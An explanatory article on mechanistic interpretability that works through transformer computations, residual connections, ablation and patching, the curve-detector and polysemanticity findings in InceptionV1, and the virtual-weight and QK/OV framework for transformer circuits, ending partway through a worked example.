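# The residual stream, circuits and progress measures in mechanistic interpretability

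## What a transformer computes and what can be examined in it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research in which researchers try to work out which algorithms a trained neural network uses. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called *weights*, by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit many examples. No programmer writes the resulting procedure, so researchers have to recover it from the numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as "reverse-engineering neural networks into human-understandable algorithms".

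Most large language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original version had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. GPT-type models keep only the decoder, which continues a text one piece at a time.

### Vectors, directions and bases

A transformer holds its intermediate results as vectors, which are lists of numbers. These vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two entries are enough for an example. The vector v = (3, 1) can be drawn as an arrow that runs three units to the right and one unit up. A *direction* is an orientation in this space, and it can be specified by a vector of length one, such as u = (0.6, 0.8). The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, so v · u = 3 × 0.6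 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Because u has length one, 2.6 is how far v extends in the direction of u. A dot product of zero would mean that the two arrows are at right angles.

A *basis* is a set of axes used to write vectors as coordinates. The vector v has coordinates 3 and 1 on the usual axes, but 2.6 and −1.8 on the rotated axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its coordinates therefore depend on the choice of axes as well as on v itself.

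A *linear map* is multiplication by a matrix. *Formulation*, a set of course notes (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), describes it row by row. Each entry of the vector scales one row of the matrix, and the output is the sum of the scaled rows. If the rows are (0, 1) and (2, 0), then v = (3, 1) maps to 3 × (0, 1) + 1 × (2, 0) = (2, 3). Mapping a sum of vectors gives the same result as mapping each vector and adding the results. Much of the later analysis of transformers depends on this property.

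### One prompt, from text to prediction

Before a transformer processes the prompt "Lima is the capital of", software splits it into *tokens*. A token can be a whole word or a piece of one (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024), but this example assumes that each of the five words is one token. The set of all possible tokens is the vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the English–German model of Vaswani and colleagues.

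The *embedding* matrix has one row for every vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the row for each token. In the original transformer, each row holds 512 numbers. The lookup turns the prompt into five vectors, one per position. Attention alone does not depend on word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each vector a pattern of sine and cosine values determined by its position. They got nearly identical results with learned position vectors.

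The five vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block, and each block computes an update and adds it to the vectors. The running total at one position is the *residual stream*.

In most current models, each block takes a normalized version of the stream as input. *Layer normalization* subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (5, 1, 3, 3) becomes roughly (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). It then applies a learned scale and shift. Some models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction and only rescale.

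An *attention head* moves information between positions. For a head at the last position, "of", let x be the vector there and z the vector at any position up to and including it; a mask excludes later positions. The head multiplies x by a matrix Q to get a query and each z by a matrix K to get a key. It computes a score for each position by taking the dot product of the query and key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each. The *softmax* function turns the scores into weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the score is 4 for "Lima" and 0 for the other four tokens, "Lima" gets 54.6/58.6, or 93 percent of the weight. The head then multiplies each z by two more matrices, V and O, averages the results using those weights, and adds the average to the stream at "of". This moves information about Lima to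 the position from which the model makes its prediction. Vaswani and colleagues used eight parallel heads in each layer, with 64 numbers in each query and key.

The *MLP* works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix B: MLP(x) = g(xA)B. In the original transformer, g was ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and the vector widened from 512 to 2,048 numbers before it shrank back. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives SwiGLU as the function in modern variants. Each number that g outputs is the activation of one *neuron*. Ferrando and colleagues present each column of A as a pattern detector. A neuron's activation depends on the dot product of its column with the stream, and sets how much of the neuron's row of B goes into the output. In the example, one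 neuron's column might match streams that combine "Lima" with "capital of", and its row of B might raise the score of "Peru".

The nonlinear step also affects which coordinates can carry meaning. In a purely linear network, one could rotate an intermediate vector and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so single coordinates need not mean anything. ReLU removes this freedom because its effect depends on the axes. It leaves (3, 1) unchanged, but on the rotated axes the same vector has coordinates (2.6, −1.8), which ReLU changes to (2.6, 0). The neurons' axes therefore form a *privileged basis*, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that single neurons are more likely to be meaningful by themselves. This is not guaranteed, since a network may also represent more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions (superposition).

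After the last layer, and often one more normalization, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by the *unembedding* matrix, which has one column per vocabulary entry. Each token's *logit* is the dot product of the vector with that token's column, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4 for "Peru", 2 for "Chile" and 1 for "Lima", their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent.

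The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "Peru", the loss is 0.17; if it is "Chile", the loss is 2.17. Training computes the loss at every position in a very large number of texts and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The loss does not reward a model for computing its predictions in a way that people can understand.

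### The residual connection

A block adds its update to the stream through a *residual connection*: output = input + update. Residual connections came out of work in 2015 on networks that were too deep to train well.

*Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) introduced layers that mix their transformed input H(x) with the original input x: y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x)). The gate T is a learned function with values between 0 and 1. Where T is near 0, the layer passes x along almost unchanged. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ordinary networks trained well at 10 layers and much worse at greater depths, while highway networks trained well even at 100 layers.

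Later that year He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, dropped the gate and wrote y = F(x) + x. They started from the observation that deep networks fitted their training data worse than shallower ones. Overfitting can't explain this, and the extra layers could have matched the shallower network by copying their input, which suggests that training fails to find that solution. With the shortcut, a layer copies its input when F is zero, and they expected zero to be easier to learn. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of their plain networks from 27.94 to 28.54 percent and lowered the error of those with shortcuts from 27.88 to 25.03 percent.

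The following year, the same group tested the shortcut itself in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). If each block only adds its update to the vector on the shortcut, the vector at any depth equals the input plus the sum of all updates so far. The gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight, then has a term that travels back from the output without passing through any weights. Multiplying the shortcut by 0.5 at each of 54 blocks would shrink that term by a factor of 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. In a 110-layer network, the plain shortcut gave an error of 6.61 percent on small images. Halving both the shortcut and the update gave 12.35 percent, and putting a learned linear map on the shortcut gave 12.22 percent. The learned map could have learned to copy its input, so a lack of expressive power does not explain its worse result.

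The shortcut helps, but the reason is less clear. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) attributes the benefit to easier gradient flow. But in their 2015 paper, He and colleagues judged vanishing gradients an unlikely cause of the trouble in their plain networks, because the gradients there had healthy sizes. They guessed that the cause was extremely slow convergence.

In both cases the purpose was to make networks easier to train. Srivastava and colleagues built the gates "to ease gradient-based training", though they also plotted the internals of their trained networks and saw many outputs stay constant over long runs of layers. Vaswani and colleagues put a residual connection around every attention and MLP block. They named more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of attention, not of the residual connections.

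They also normalized after each addition, which rescales the running total at every step. Later models normalize the input of each block instead, which leaves only addition on the main path. The final vector at "of" is then the sum of the token's embedding and every update the heads and MLPs added there, and the study of transformer circuits started from this sum.

### Activations, circuits and training trajectories

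Changing "Lima" to "Quito" in the prompt changes the vectors at that position and later positions, but not the weights. The numbers in these vectors are *activations*, and researchers examine them to find what the network represents on a particular input. They call a represented property, such as "this city is in Peru", a *feature*. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the field has no agreed definition of the word, though most authors mean a property of the input that a person can recognize.

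The same activation can arise in different ways. A neuron with the value 4 may have received an input of 1 through a weight of 4 or an input of 2 through a weight of 2. To learn how the network gets from "Lima" to "Peru", one therefore has to trace the weights that turn some representations into others. A *circuit* is a part of the network, made of components and the connections between them, that does an identifiable job. In this example, it might consist of the head that carries information from "Lima" to "of" and the neurons that produce "Peru". The circuit stays in place across prompts, but it may contribute almost nothing on a prompt about cooking.

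Weights change throughout training, so researchers can save copies of a network along the way, run the same prompt through each copy and follow a *trajectory*. For example, the loss on "Peru" might drop suddenly at step 10,000, while the head's attention to "Lima" has been climbing since step 2,000. Researchers could not tell from the finished network alone whether the circuit had formed gradually or all at once. Underlying quantities that change smoothly while behaviour changes suddenly are called *progress measures*.

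### Correlation and ablation

Suppose that at one point in a small network, the activation at "of" consists of two numbers, a and b. Both are 1 when the prompt names Lima and −1 when it names Santiago. The next step computes the logit of "Peru" minus the logit of "Chile" as 4a + 0b. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, could identify the country from b alone with 100 percent accuracy, even though b has no effect on the answer. An earlier layer may write b as a by-product, and training need not remove it because it does no harm.

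In this toy model, the zero is easy to see. In a real transformer, many later heads and MLPs read from the same vector, and we learn little from inspecting the weights one by one. An *ablation* tests whether an activation affects the output by removing or replacing it, recomputing everything that follows, and comparing the outputs. On the Lima prompt, the intact network gives a difference of 4, which is a 98 percent preference for "Peru" over "Chile". Setting b to zero leaves the difference at 4, while setting a to zero reduces it to 0, making the two countries equally likely. Both numbers carry the information, but only a affects the answer. Ferrando and colleagues describe this in terms of causal inference, where the network is a graph of computations and the experimenter fixes the value of one node.

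The choice of replacement affects the result. Add a third number c, which equals 10 on every prompt, and let the formula be 4a + c − 10. Setting c to zero moves the difference on the Lima prompt from 4 to −6, and the model answers "Chile" even though c carries no information about any country. This happens because the rest of the network never receives a zero for c in normal use. Replacing c with its average over many prompts, which is also 10, correctly leaves the output unchanged. Experimenters can also insert the value from a single other prompt. Taking a from the Santiago run changes the difference to −4. Techniques for doing this systematically are called *activation patching*.

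A null result can also mislead. If the formula were 4 times the larger of a and b, removing either number alone on the Lima prompt would change nothing, but removing both would bring the difference to 0. Real models contain such backups. Ferrando and colleagues cite studies in which a model kept its performance after losing a large share of its attention heads, and others in which later components compensated for a removed component, an effect known as self-repair.

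If the network can no longer produce the answer without *a*, this proves that it depends on *a* for this prompt, but not which concept *a* represents. It could be "a city in Peru" or merely the word "Lima". To tell which, one would have to repeat the ablation on prompts about Cusco and Arequipa.

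## Features and circuits in image models, 2020–2021

Researchers first developed the ideas of features and circuits on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying networks one neuron at a time, and even one weight at a time. They mainly studied InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published the essay and its sequels. Distill describes the series as "early stage exploratory research".

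InceptionV1 is a *convolutional network*. Each layer has a grid of positions over the image, and each neuron applies the same weights at every position, so its output is a map of where in the image it responds. In a 5×5 convolution, a neuron's value at one position depends on a square of 25 positions in the layer below. The network multiplies the activation of every lower neuron at each of those positions by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies ReLU. Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the neurons form a privileged basis, as in a transformer's MLP, which makes single neurons a reasonable place to start.

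### Three claims and the doubts about them

Olah and colleagues made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and often simply to single neurons.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. People can study and understand both features and circuits rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the claim of universality.

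"Zoom In" calls all three of its claims speculative. It compares them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which have lasted and one of which was badly wrong. It also presents its claims partly as advice about how to study networks.

Many researchers doubted that networks contain meaningful features beyond simple edges. Some work suggested that image networks rely mostly on texture, local structure or patterns that people cannot perceive. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained on ImageNet were biased towards texture. Others accepted that meaningful neurons exist but thought that uninterpretable ones mattered more, or that researchers had misread neurons that looked interpretable.

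The disagreement is hard to settle by looking at photographs. Olah's slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) give the example of neuron 4b:409 (number 409 in layer 4b), which fires on pictures of dog heads. It might detect heads, snouts anywhere in a large area, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Ordinary pictures of dogs contain all three.

### Testing whether a neuron detects curves

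The team chose curve detectors as its main case because they lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and detectors for ears or faces, which many people did not. Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors, each with its own preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues listed seven tests, four of which examine how the neurons respond to images. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) carried out these four in *Curve Detectors*, mostly on neuron 3b:379. They wanted to show that curves themselves make the neuron fire, that many kinds of curve do so, that little else does, and that the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

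*Feature visualization* adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. For the curve detectors, it produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewards varied images. Everything in the resulting picture is there because it raised the activation, so the test shows a causal link between the image's features and the neuron's firing. Olah's visualization of neuron 4b:409 showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged as a head, which is evidence against the neuron detecting fur alone. But the method shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, so it could miss a curve detector's weaker response to something quite different.

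*Dataset examples* cover the rest of that range. Cammarata and colleagues ran ImageNet images through the network and found that 3b:379 fired in only 11 percent of cases. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and images with no curve. The strongest activations came from curves, and the groups separated cleanly. However, strong activations are very rare, and many of the images that activated the neuron weakly were labelled as having no curve.

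To judge how much these weak responses matter, the researchers weighted activations by size as well as frequency. An activation of 1,000 on 1 percent of images adds ten times as much to a neuron's average output as an activation of 10 on 10 percent of images. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55 percent of the output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. They also multiplied the activations in the layer below by their weights to trace what made 3b:379 fire, and found faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had missed. The same method helped with images of clocks, which are common among the strongest examples and could suggest that the neuron detects clocks. Their explanation for the remaining 45 percent is plausible, but that is a large share, and the only labeller was an author who had begun to see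 afterimages of curves.

Synthetic examples allow researchers to vary one property at a time. The team drew curves of many radii and orientations, and the best of them raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Colour and brightness made little difference. Straight edges partially activated the neuron in a narrow band of orientations, which is consistent with treating a line as a curve of infinite radius. Corners activated it when one arm lay along the preferred curve, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner off. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. No one can draw every possible shape, so these drawings can't rule out an unexpected trigger.

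To test *joint tuning*, the researchers rotated photographs that made one detector fire. As its response faded, the next detector in the family began to respond. This shows that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, but any family of oriented detectors would pass this test, even one that did not detect curves. The detectors also cover the full 360 degrees less completely than Olah and colleagues suggested. *Curve Detectors* reports two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to two orientations help to fill these gaps. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, to the same layers and found curve features in gaps that no single neuron covered.

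### How early curves build later ones

The remaining three tests use the weights. The curve detectors in layer 3b get their input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in layer 3a. A 5×5 convolution connects each early detector to each later one through 25 weights, which can be drawn as a small square picture. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors share an orientation, the picture shows a curve, with strong positive weights along an arc and small negative or zero weights around it. An early detector that fires at a point on the arc has detected a short piece of curve running along it, which raises the later detector's activation.

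Suppose five of the 25 weights lie on the arc and equal 1, while the other 20 equal −0.2. If the early detector fires with strength 1 at all five points on the arc, the total is 5. If it fires at five scattered points, only one of them on the arc, the total is 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. The later neuron therefore responds strongly only when the pieces line up into a longer curve.

Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, which may explain why the detectors in 3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees and those in 3b do not. If an opposing curve activates the opposing early detector at 1 and the matching one at 0.3 at some point on the arc, weights of −1 and 1 give a combined contribution of −0.7, so the weak response in 3a does not carry over to 3b.

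The *feature implementation* test, which rests on this analysis, is whether a method for detecting curves can be read off the weights. Olah and colleagues could read one, and they saw no sign that anything else also made the neurons fire. But they found a long tail of smaller weights whose role they did not understand. The 5×5 weights are also a simplification. In many parts of InceptionV1, a 1×1 convolution compresses the lower layer into fewer channels, followed by a ReLU and then the larger convolution. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the two convolutions together, which leaves out the ReLU between them.

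*Feature use* is evidence from what later neurons do with the curve detectors. Neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use them as expected. This supports the interpretation of the curve detectors only if the later neurons are also interpreted correctly, which can be a matter of judgement. For example, neuron 406 in layer 4a looks like a detector of upward curves with odd responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles.

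*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) adds evidence that depends less on reading weights by eye. Its method prunes a network down to the weights that preserve one neuron's responses to chosen images. For a circle detector, arcs at different rotations depended on separable sets of weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared a set. This is what one would expect if the network assembles circles from curves.

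The most demanding test is to write the circuit by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors from scratch using ideas taken from the trained network. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The circuit begins with Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a particular orientation. These feed rudimentary line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and early curves. The last layer combines those into curve detectors.

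Rohin Shah writes in the *Alignment Newsletter* that the curve detector circuit has around 50,000 parameters. People can understand so many because the same pattern of weights recurs at different rotations, a symmetry called *equivariance*. Someone who understands one curve detector can understand the other nine with little extra effort. Shah estimates that such symmetries reduce the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of 1,000 parameters.

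On synthetic curves, the hand-built neurons in *Curve Circuits* approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but Shah notes that they were less robust to colour and texture. The stages in the program are therefore enough to detect drawn curves, but photographs require something more, which the trained network contains. Two different sets of weights can give similar outputs, so a successful copy does not prove that the original works the same way. The case for the curve circuit is strong because the hand-written weights agree with the interpretation of the trained ones.

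Curve detectors were a favourable example because they are close to the input and easy to draw, and, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out, biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. High-low frequency detectors are better evidence against the suspicion that the researchers found only what they expected, because the researchers had not predicted them. These neurons fire where fine detail on one side of an area meets a smooth region on the other, as happens when an object stands in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues still judged that all seven tests could be adapted to them.

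The claim that a typical neuron is understandable was partly an extrapolation from the neurons the team understood. Olah said in 2020 that they understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 percent coverage in the early layers.

### Dog heads, cars and neuron 4e:55

Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads through four deeper layers of the network. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to both. The network could instead have recognized dogs from eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement. Olah reports that when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is more direct evidence about the network's behaviour than the weights alone.

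In layer 4c, a single neuron detects cars. It combines features for windows, car bodies and wheels from the layer below, and is excited by windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than passing it to another dedicated car detector.

Because the network separates cars from dogs in an earlier layer than the one that mixes them, Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixture does not come from an inability to tell them apart. They called the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. In 2020 this was a proposal based on a few circuits, without a worked-out theory.

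Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues saw no subtle feature common to all of these images. They concluded that the neuron is polysemantic rather than a detector of some shared shape, such as the similar arrangement of headlights on a car and eyes on a face.

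That conclusion rests on not having seen a common property, which is weaker evidence than the several positive tests for curves. In 2026, Cammarata himself wrote that the standard evidence for polysemantic neurons "was misread", as quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*.

If the 2020 reading is right, polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to interpret. The weight between an early and a late curve detector describes how one kind of curve affects another. But if two neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 connections that cannot be considered individually. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network into one with a separate unit for each meaning, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

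A neuron with several meanings can still be studied one meaning at a time. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* finds separate circuits for such a neuron's responses to terriers and to metal cylinders. As a control, the paper also divides the images at random, with both kinds in each half, and the two resulting circuits overlap heavily. The separation therefore reflects the content of the images and isn't just a result of dividing them. However, someone has to sort the images first, which requires knowing what the meanings are.

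### The evidence for universality

Researchers already agreed that the first layer of networks trained on natural images tends to learn Gabor filters. Earlier studies had also found highly correlated neurons in different networks. Olah and colleagues did not think this evidence settled whether different networks learn the same features, because two different features can be correlated. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies will often fire on the same pictures.

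"Zoom In" reports that curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reports a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. The paper calls this evidence "anecdotal". According to the paper, establishing universality would require carefully characterizing several features in many models, then showing that the same weights connect them over several layers. The paper does not do this, and it leaves open whether the low-level features are the rule or an exception.

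The range of tasks was also narrow, since ImageNet and Places365 both consist of photographs. Olah mentioned some networks trained to play Atari games as a possible counterexample, because they seemed largely not to learn features that track meaningful properties. He left open when and why such features form.

Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could continue if universality proved false, but would have to change. Researchers could build a catalogue of features and use it on each new model if the same features recurred everywhere. Otherwise, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these were not replaced every year. Language models posed a further problem. The curve circuit was manageable largely because a curve can appear at any angle, and Shah wondered whether language has any comparable symmetry.

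## The residual stream and attention circuits, 2021

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) relied on linearity rather than a symmetry like that of curves. Without MLPs, most of the steps in a transformer are linear. The group, which included Olah, worked at the AI company Anthropic. They studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers with an MLP in each. Their typical layer had 12 heads with 64 numbers in each query, key and value, and the stream held 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per position. They wrote that most of the mathematics was not new, and saw their contribution as using it to reverse engineer trained models.

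### A stream that only adds

With e for the embedding of a token and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for the updates at its position, the residual stream after n blocks is

x = e + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ.

Each block begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call *reading*. It ends by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream, which they call *writing*. They call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The lack of processing is unusual even among residual networks. The ResNets used for images apply a nonlinear function either to the running total itself or to what each block reads from it.

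The heads within a layer also add their outputs independently, although Vaswani and colleagues stacked the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplied it by one large matrix. Suppose two heads produce the single numbers 2 and 3, and the matrix has columns (1, 0) and (1, 2). The stacked vector (2, 3) gives 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 2) = (5, 6). Each term depends on only one head, so we can split the matrix into a block of columns for each head and add the resulting vectors. Stacking runs faster on a computer, but writing the result as a sum shows what each head contributed.

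### Virtual weights

Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so a matrix stands to the left of the vector it multiplies, and the rightmost matrix in a product acts first. Let an early layer write its activations a with the matrix W, and let a later layer read with the matrix R. The later layer then receives

Rx = R(Wa + everything else) = (RW)a + R(everything else).

Multiplying the later layer's input matrix R by the earlier layer's output matrix W gives RW, which acts like a direct connection between the two layers. The entries of RW are called *virtual weights*. For example, an early neuron with activation 2 that writes along (1, 2, 0) adds (2, 4, 0) to the stream. A later neuron with reading weights (3, 1, 5) receives 6 + 4 = 10 from it, which is the activation of 2 times a virtual weight of 5. If the later neuron's reading weights are (2, −1, 4) instead, the virtual weight is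 2 − 2 = 0, so the early neuron has no direct effect on it at any activation.

The layers in between add further terms to the stream but don't change this one, so the same formula applies to neighbouring and distant layers. Circuit researchers still use this picture. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) represents a model as a graph in which the output of any component can influence any later one, including those in non-adjacent layers.

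A large virtual weight shows that two components could communicate, but not that they do. They may never be active on the same text, or the weight may be a by-product of features that share space in the stream (an *interference weight*).

### Subspaces and bandwidth

Components can use the same stream without disturbing one another if they use different directions. A *subspace* is the set of all vectors that can be built from given directions. A head whose value vector has 64 numbers can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream. If it writes only along the first 64 axes and a later head reads only from the next 64, all virtual weights between them are zero. Information that a layer writes to a subspace stays there unless another layer deletes it.

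The attention heads of trained models do not divide the residual stream neatly into separate subspaces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the matrices that different heads use to copy information. The raw matrices overlap about as much as random ones would, except for those of one pair of heads. Weighting the matrices by the data that pass through them gives very weak signs that heads read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones.

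The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the stream connects the 25 layers below to the 25 above, and each group therefore has 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of them free for other layers. Because the free dimensions are still far too few to give each neuron its own direction, Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layers communicate in superposition.

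A component can free up space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what it reads. If the stream contains 3u, where u is a unit vector, a component that reads the 3 and writes −3u leaves zero. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and heads that attend mainly to the current token and write roughly the negative of part of what they read. They treated these as hints of "memory management", and noted that such components might delete information only in some contexts.

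### Rotating the stream

One can rotate the whole stream, like any intermediate vector in a linear network, if every matrix that touches it changes too. Let M be a rotation matrix and Mᵀ its transpose, which reverses the rotation. Multiply the embedding matrix and every writing matrix by M on the left, so that the stream becomes Mx. Then multiply every reading matrix, including the unembedding, by Mᵀ on the right. Each layer now reads

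(RMᵀ)(Mx) = Rx,

exactly as before, and the model's outputs do not change. With reading weights (1, 2), the vector (3, 1) gives 3 + 2 = 5. On the rotated axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the vector becomes (2.6, −1.8) and the reading weights become (2.2, 0.4), which gives 5.72 − 0.72 = 5. The model behaves identically whether the first coordinate is 3 or 2.6. The rotation has to be the same everywhere: as *ARO* (2026) points out, the embeddings, all layers and the output matrix must share it, because they all use the same stream.

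The stream therefore has no privileged basis, and neither do a head's queries, keys and values, although tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations do. In InceptionV1, researchers could begin by asking what a single neuron detects, but asking the same of a single coordinate of the stream makes little sense in this framework. Training may still favour particular axes, and Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reported in 2023 that individual coordinates have special significance in practice.

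Normalization limits which changes of basis are possible. Without it, any invertible matrix would work, not just a rotation, provided that the matrices reading from the stream undo it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that once a model rescales the stream by its length, the change of basis needs an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, because these preserve length. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, uses this symmetry in models whose normalization only rescales, after moving the learned scales into the neighbouring matrices.

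Full layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which does depend on the axes. Subtracting the mean from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), and rotating the result gives (−0.2, −1.4). If the rotation comes first, the vector is (2.6, −1.8), and subtracting its mean of 0.4 gives (2.2, −2.2). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the difference to the mean singling out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The problem can be fixed because subtracting the mean is a linear map. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes layer normalization as a matrix that subtracts the mean, followed by a rescaling and learned constants. Moving the matrix into the neighbouring layers leaves only the rescaling, so rotating before or after normalization gives the same result.

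Others had already applied the unembedding to the stream at intermediate layers to see how a prediction develops. Elhage and colleagues decided that the stream was not the fundamental object to study, because it is a sum of many contributions that its coordinates do not separate. A virtual weight connects one component that writes to the stream with one that reads from it, and rotating the stream by a matrix M leaves the weight unchanged because (RMᵀ)(MW) = RW. If both ends are tokens or interpretable neurons, a person can also say what the weight connects.

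### The QK and OV circuits

To apply this to an attention head, start with what it writes. With values Vxⱼ and attention weights aᵢⱼ, the output at position i is O times the weighted average of the values. Because multiplication by O is linear, it can go inside the sum:

output at i = O Σⱼ aᵢⱼVxⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(OV)xⱼ.

Leaving out the division by a constant, the score of the query Qxᵢ against the key Kxⱼ is

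(Qxᵢ)ᵀ(Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ.

The four matrices of the head therefore affect the model only through two products. QᵀK determines where the head attends, and OV determines what it writes if it attends there. Queries, keys and values are intermediate steps that can be skipped. In the toy models both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64. Multiplying them out helps in understanding the model, though it would be a very inefficient way to run it.

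In the first layer of these models, the stream at each position is the embedding of the token there, because the models add information about position only when they compute queries and keys. Let E be the embedding matrix, now with one column per token, and U the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. Each head in this layer then has two tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The *QK circuit*, EᵀQᵀKE, contains the score for every pair of a *destination* token, where the head writes, and a *source* token, to which it may attend. The *OV circuit*, UOVE, shows how much attending fully to each source token would change the logit of each possible next token.

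Suppose that the vocabulary consists of "Lima", "of" and "Peru", the stream has two dimensions, and the embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). One head has one-number queries, keys and values. With Q = (0, 1), the query is 1 for "of" and 0 for the other two tokens. With K = (2, 0), the keys are 2, 0 and −2. With V = (1, 0), the values are 1, 0 and −1, and the head writes its averaged value times (0, 3). The rows of U are (−1, 0) for "Lima", (0, −1) for "of" and (0, 1) for "Peru". Multiplying everything out gives these numbers:

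| | Source "Lima" | Source "of" | Source "Peru" |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK: score when the destination is "of" | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| OV: change in logit of "Lima" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OV: change in logit of "of" | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| OV: change in logit of "Peru" | 3 | 0 | −3 |

When the destination is "Lima" or "Peru", all scores are 0 because the query is 0.

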